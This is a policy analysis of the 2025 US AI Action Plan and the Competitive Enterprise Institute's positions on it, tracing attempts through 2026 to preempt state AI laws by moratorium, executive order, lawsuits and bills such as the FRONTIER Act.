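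The plan would have agencies identify federal land for private data centres and their power plants. The White House argued that permitting rules make it almost impossible to build fast enough, while China has rapidly expanded its power supply. Crews feared "federalizing data center siting". In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump's AI Action Plan*, he also criticised a related order for the Department of Energy to develop AI infrastructure at government sites, and pointed out that Republicans had until recently wanted to abolish the department. Not all of his free-market allies shared this concern. Chilson and Smith had asked the government to open federal land to all kinds of energy development. Whether the federal land policy amounts to central planning depends on how freely companies can choose and compete for sites.

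Paige Lambermont, a CEI research fellow, mostly welcomed the plan's attempts to speed up construction. The National Environmental Policy Act makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. Chilson and Smith reported that agencies had spent 3.8 years on the average full impact statement they finished in 2024, and 2.2 years on the median one. The plan recommends exempting data-centre work that normally has no significant effect on the environment, and expanding a fast-track process for large projects.

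Lambermont objected that permitting reform should help every industry. A power line to a steelworks can face the same delays as one to a data centre. She also noted that the president has limited power to do this alone, since only Congress can amend NEPA, the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act.

Under the Action Plan, the Department of Homeland Security would lead a centre where operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, share information about threats to AI systems. The department would also issue guidance on AI vulnerabilities. The White House pointed out that many operators have little money for defence and that using AI exposes them to new kinds of attack. Wayne Crews of CEI feared that the centre could add to a surveillance system that a later administration might abuse. His suspicion is hard to reconcile with CEI's view, in its January agenda, that national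 security agencies were often best equipped to deal with bad actors.

Under the Action Plan, NIST would remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks. The White House said this would protect free speech. Crews liked the deletions but not the framework, which he saw as a way for Washington to set priorities for the whole industry. The framework is voluntary, so his objection matters most if agencies or large customers start requiring companies to follow it.

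Crews instead proposed "a national pause" on AI subsidies, centralised frameworks and partnerships between government and business. He would also have limited the government's own use of AI. On this view, the plan's main fault was that it was an attempt to direct the industry at all, and few changes to individual measures would have satisfied him.

### Does agreement show influence?

The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* described the plan as the product of the request for information. But the plan does not identify which comments it drew on. Its 30 footnotes cite laws, executive orders, government documents and a speech by Vice President Vance, but no public comments.

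The best evidence that the plan borrowed an idea would be an unusual proposal that appeared first in a single filing. The closest candidate is the funding condition, which comes from the Abundance Institute. On 14 March, Chilson and Smith proposed that agencies issue guidance on when a state's AI rules would disqualify the state from federal programmes, and named the funds for chip manufacturing and broadband. They also asked the government to rename the AI Safety Institute the "AI Standards Institute". In June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

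Even these matches do not prove that the plan drew on Chilson and Smith's proposals. The plan's funding condition is milder than the one they wanted and does not specify any programmes. The White House could also have taken the idea from the Senate, which considered its own funding condition shortly before the plan came out. The plan omits several of their other proposals, including an exemption for federal contractors from state AI rules that would hinder their work.

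The R Street Institute had also asked for a review of agency rules and a voluntary role for NIST, and the plan contains versions of both. But much of what R Street recommended was already Trump's policy. R Street noted that in 2020, during Trump's first administration, OMB had told agencies to reduce barriers to AI and encouraged them to address "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative" state laws. R Street urged restraint on export controls, but the White House proposed new restrictions on parts for chip-making equipment.

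Business groups held views similar to CEI's. In its March filing, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) endorsed Executive Order 14179 and warned against overregulation. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, asked for "permissionless innovation" the same month. In August, Richards (2025), writing for the Chamber, was pleased that the plan included many of the Chamber's core principles. Because other groups shared these views, the plan could match CEI's principles without CEI having influenced it.

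The administration had also committed itself to deregulation before any of these groups filed. Besides Order 14179, Trump had signed another order in January that set a general policy of deregulation, and the plan bases OMB's review on that order. In February, Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. CEI had argued for deregulation for decades and may have influenced the people who wrote these orders, but any such influence would predate the request for information.

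The plan's handling of preemption suggests that even a widely shared request had limited influence. Melugin had asked Congress to pass a federal law against restrictive state rules, and R Street and the Abundance Institute both asked the administration to seek one. The White House left that request out of the plan, and Richards was still calling for a "learning period" to give Congress time to write a national framework.

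## Did Washington override state AI laws, as CEI wanted?

By December 2026 Congress had passed no law preempting state AI rules. The Senate had rejected one attempt by 99 votes to 1. President Trump had turned to lawsuits and threats to state funding, but most state laws remained in force. CEI supported the president's efforts but kept asking for a statute.

### The moratorium of 2025

Congress came closest to overriding state AI laws in May 2025, two months before the Action Plan appeared, when the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill. One clause would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Colorado, for example, could not have enforced its law on AI in hiring until 2035, and no federal rule would have replaced it.

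Republicans were using a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort in the Senate, therefore tied the moratorium to federal money. To win votes, supporters also cut it to five years, exempted "generally applicable" laws and limited it to states that accepted new broadband funding, according to LawAI, a research institute. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated the shorter version with Cruz but soon abandoned it because she thought it would still leave children unprotected online. She then proposed removing the moratorium, and the Senate agreed on 1 July.

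The vote to remove the moratorium exaggerates the opposition to it, since even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. But the law firm DLA Piper noted in *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) that members of both parties and some governors had objected. LawAI found that in the following months more politicians came to oppose overriding state rules without replacing them. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, considered the vote a clear rejection of the moratorium but saw lasting pressure to move authority from the states to Washington.

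The original clause also had a constitutional weakness. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that, under Supreme Court precedent, Congress may not forbid states to legislate in a field unless it also regulates the private companies or people involved. Congress could probably meet this requirement by passing the light regulation CEI prefers.

### CEI's October comments

CEI renewed its request on 27 October, when Melugin and Alex Reinauer, a research fellow, answered OSTP's second request for information. OSTP had asked only about federal regulations, but *CEI comments on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* begins with state laws and says preempting them should be the administration's "foremost priority" in AI regulatory reform.

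They cited about 1,000 AI bills that states had enacted or were still considering, and argued that complying with them put American companies at a disadvantage. But companies don't have to comply with pending bills, most of which never pass. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that also wants preemption, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and only 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The number enacted is a better guide to what companies face, though it doesn't show how demanding each law is.

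Most of the comment dealt with antitrust. CEI first criticized the 2023 Merger Guidelines, which measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. If six companies sell AI coding tools, with shares of 30, 20, 20, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, the total is 2,000. If two of the smallest merge, it rises to 2,200. Under the previous guidelines, officials presumed that a merger was harmful only if the total ended above 2,500. The 2023 guidelines lowered that threshold to 1,800, so the two small companies would now have to rebut the presumption that their merger was harmful.

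CEI repeated Melugin's April warning about investment in start-ups and added that officials might block mergers that benefit consumers. CEI thought neither case law nor established economic theory supported the lower threshold, but the government had used the same figure from 1982 until 2010.

CEI's second concern was collaboration between competitors. AI developers often depend on large cloud companies for money and computing power, and the FTC had studied such partnerships in a January 2025 report. Rival developers may also want to warn each other about an attack on their models or a dangerous capability. Without guidance, their lawyers may worry that such warnings look like collusion. CEI argued that AI safety and security are closely connected and that new guidelines should cover both. This was one of CEI's few requests to the government that would directly help developers work together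 on safety.

### Could the FCC act alone?

TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, answered the same request from OSTP and also supported preemption. But it argued that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which the Action Plan had asked to review state AI laws, has no statutory authority to preempt them. TechFreedom expected courts to reject any attempt to override laws that do not directly affect communications networks.

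The objection is more persuasive because it came from TechFreedom, which wanted state laws overridden but concluded that only Congress could override them. CEI's comment did not rely on the FCC either.

### The December 2025 order

Republican lawmakers tried again in November, this time through the annual defence bill, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. A draft executive order with the same aim leaked on 19 November, and Bullock (2025) analysed it in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*. The White House apparently held the order back while Congress considered the matter. Congress again failed to act, and Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December.

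A president cannot override state law by executive order, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb explained in *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025). Trump instead told several agencies to put pressure on the states. Most of the agencies were late, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) by Jung, a lawyer at TechFreedom.

| Agency | Instruction | What followed |
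|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Form a task force to sue over state AI laws | Formed it on 9 January 2026 |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state laws by 11 March and deny those states some broadband money | Had published neither the list nor the funding rule by late June |
| FCC | Consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state laws, after Commerce publishes its list | Was still waiting for Commerce in late June |
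| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain by 11 March when the federal ban on deception overrides state AI laws | Proposed a statement on 1 July |

The money at stake was whatever remained in a federal broadband programme after states had paid to build networks.

The heading of the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *AI Executive Order preempts state regulation, promotes US competitiveness* overstates the order's effect. Melugin's statement was more accurate. She called for federal preemption of "most" state AI regulation and said "Congress should codify this approach", which would have been unnecessary if the order had already displaced state law.

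Trump's remarks at the signing fit less well with CEI's views. *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that he wanted "a central source of approval" for developers. Taken literally, that would mean federal licensing, which CEI opposes. The order did not create a licensing system, and he may only have meant that companies should deal with one government instead of fifty.

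On 28 January 2026 Melugin signed a letter to Congress with more than forty other groups. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) asked for a temporary override of "certain" state laws specific to AI while Congress wrote a national framework. Existing laws and federal agencies would continue to apply. The request was more modest than CEI's October comment, which mentioned no time limit, and it resembled the "learning period" R Street had proposed. The signatories did not specify how long the override should last or which laws it should cover. The letter is CEI's most recent known statement on preemption.

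### The lawsuits

The first test was Colorado's AI law, which required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law on 9 April 2026, arguing that fear of liability would push companies to adjust their systems until different groups got similar results. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, as Axios reported in *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

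The Justice Department's complaint alleged that Colorado was compelling discrimination by race, sex and religion in violation of the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The complaint did not depend on a national AI policy. A victory on equal protection grounds would threaten similar discrimination laws, but not a state law requiring developers to report safety incidents.

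Jung counted the case as the task force's first win because the court stopped enforcement three days later. But both sides had asked for the pause (Gibson 2026, *xAI v. Weiser*), and the judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement based on notifying people about AI use. The lawsuit probably added to the pressure for change, but Colorado's legislators had already delayed the original law once.

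The FTC then targeted the law Colorado had just repealed and replaced, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. On 1 July it sought comment on a policy statement under which such a law would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. The administration argues that if a state pushes a developer to alter truthful output to avoid unequal results, the altered output deceives users, so the state law conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. That does not follow if the company can obey both laws, for instance by telling users about the adjustment.

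The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the FTC that the agency has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). At most, a policy statement would show what the FTC intends to argue, and a judge would still have to agree.

xAI had less success in Minnesota, which had banned AI tools that make realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. Each violation carries a penalty of $500,000. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, and argued that it restricted free speech. The Justice Department backed the company in August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not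 shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed. Like the pause in Colorado, this ruling left the main constitutional question open.

### State laws in force

The order did not stop states from legislating. In *Trump's AI Preemption Executive Order* (2025), the law firm Goodwin noted that many state AI rules were due to take effect within weeks of the signing. In January 2026, California began requiring developers of the most powerful models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. That month, Texas also began prohibiting AI systems designed to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully, and Illinois began requiring employers to tell workers when AI is used in decisions such as hiring.

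By June, states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois legislators had passed a safety bill for advanced models. In Connecticut, CCIA argued that a broad AI bill risked fragmenting regulation and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it.

In December 2026, companies must still obey state AI laws unless a court blocks one or the state changes it. An employer in Illinois that fails to notify its workers cannot use Executive Order 14365 as a defence. As of 29 November, neither the task force nor the FTC had obtained a ruling that federal law overrides a state AI law. The law firm Ropes & Gray had warned in *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) that the administration's legal theories might face significant obstacles in court.

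### Preemption in exchange for federal rules

The administration went back to Congress on 20 March 2026 with a legislative framework calling for preemption of state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". That month Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, released a draft bill that would override state laws conflicting with its provisions. She had opposed displacing state laws without federal rules to replace them, and her draft included such rules.

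In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model with unprecedented hacking ability. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that the announcement markedly changed how administration officials discussed AI's dangers. Until then, they had mostly dismissed the national security risks and focused on preempting state safety laws.

On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that combined federal safety rules with preemption. For three years, the draft would override state regulation of how companies develop AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use AI, so a state rule on hiring software would stay in force. In return, developers of the most advanced models would have to be open about risks, report critical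 incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Bullock thought the proposal was the best federal framework yet for the safety of advanced models, but that as written it would do more harm than good because of its preemption clause. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, opposed any attempt to preempt the states. Anthropic wanted courts to read a preemption clause narrowly and resolve doubts in the states' favour.

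Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve general laws, protections for minors and rules for businesses that use AI.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would make the federal rules a floor. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, for example, a state could keep a 72-hour deadline but not a 30-day one. A developer working nationwide would then have to meet the 72-hour deadline, so the strictest state would still set the standard for everyone, an outcome CEI has complained about. The original bill would have served CEI's aim better, but its federal duties would be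 hard to reconcile with CEI's demand for evidence of harm before regulation.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to reintroduce theirs. A Democratic House is unlikely to revive a moratorium that blocks state laws without replacing them.

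Trump can still veto a bill he considers too strict, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) saw this as an opening for light regulation that addresses the main concerns about AI, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected differing state laws to persist but thought the new Congress might produce a federal standard. Any such standard would probably need enough regulation for Democrats and enough preemption for Trump, and a federal minimum that states could exceed might not preempt enough for him.
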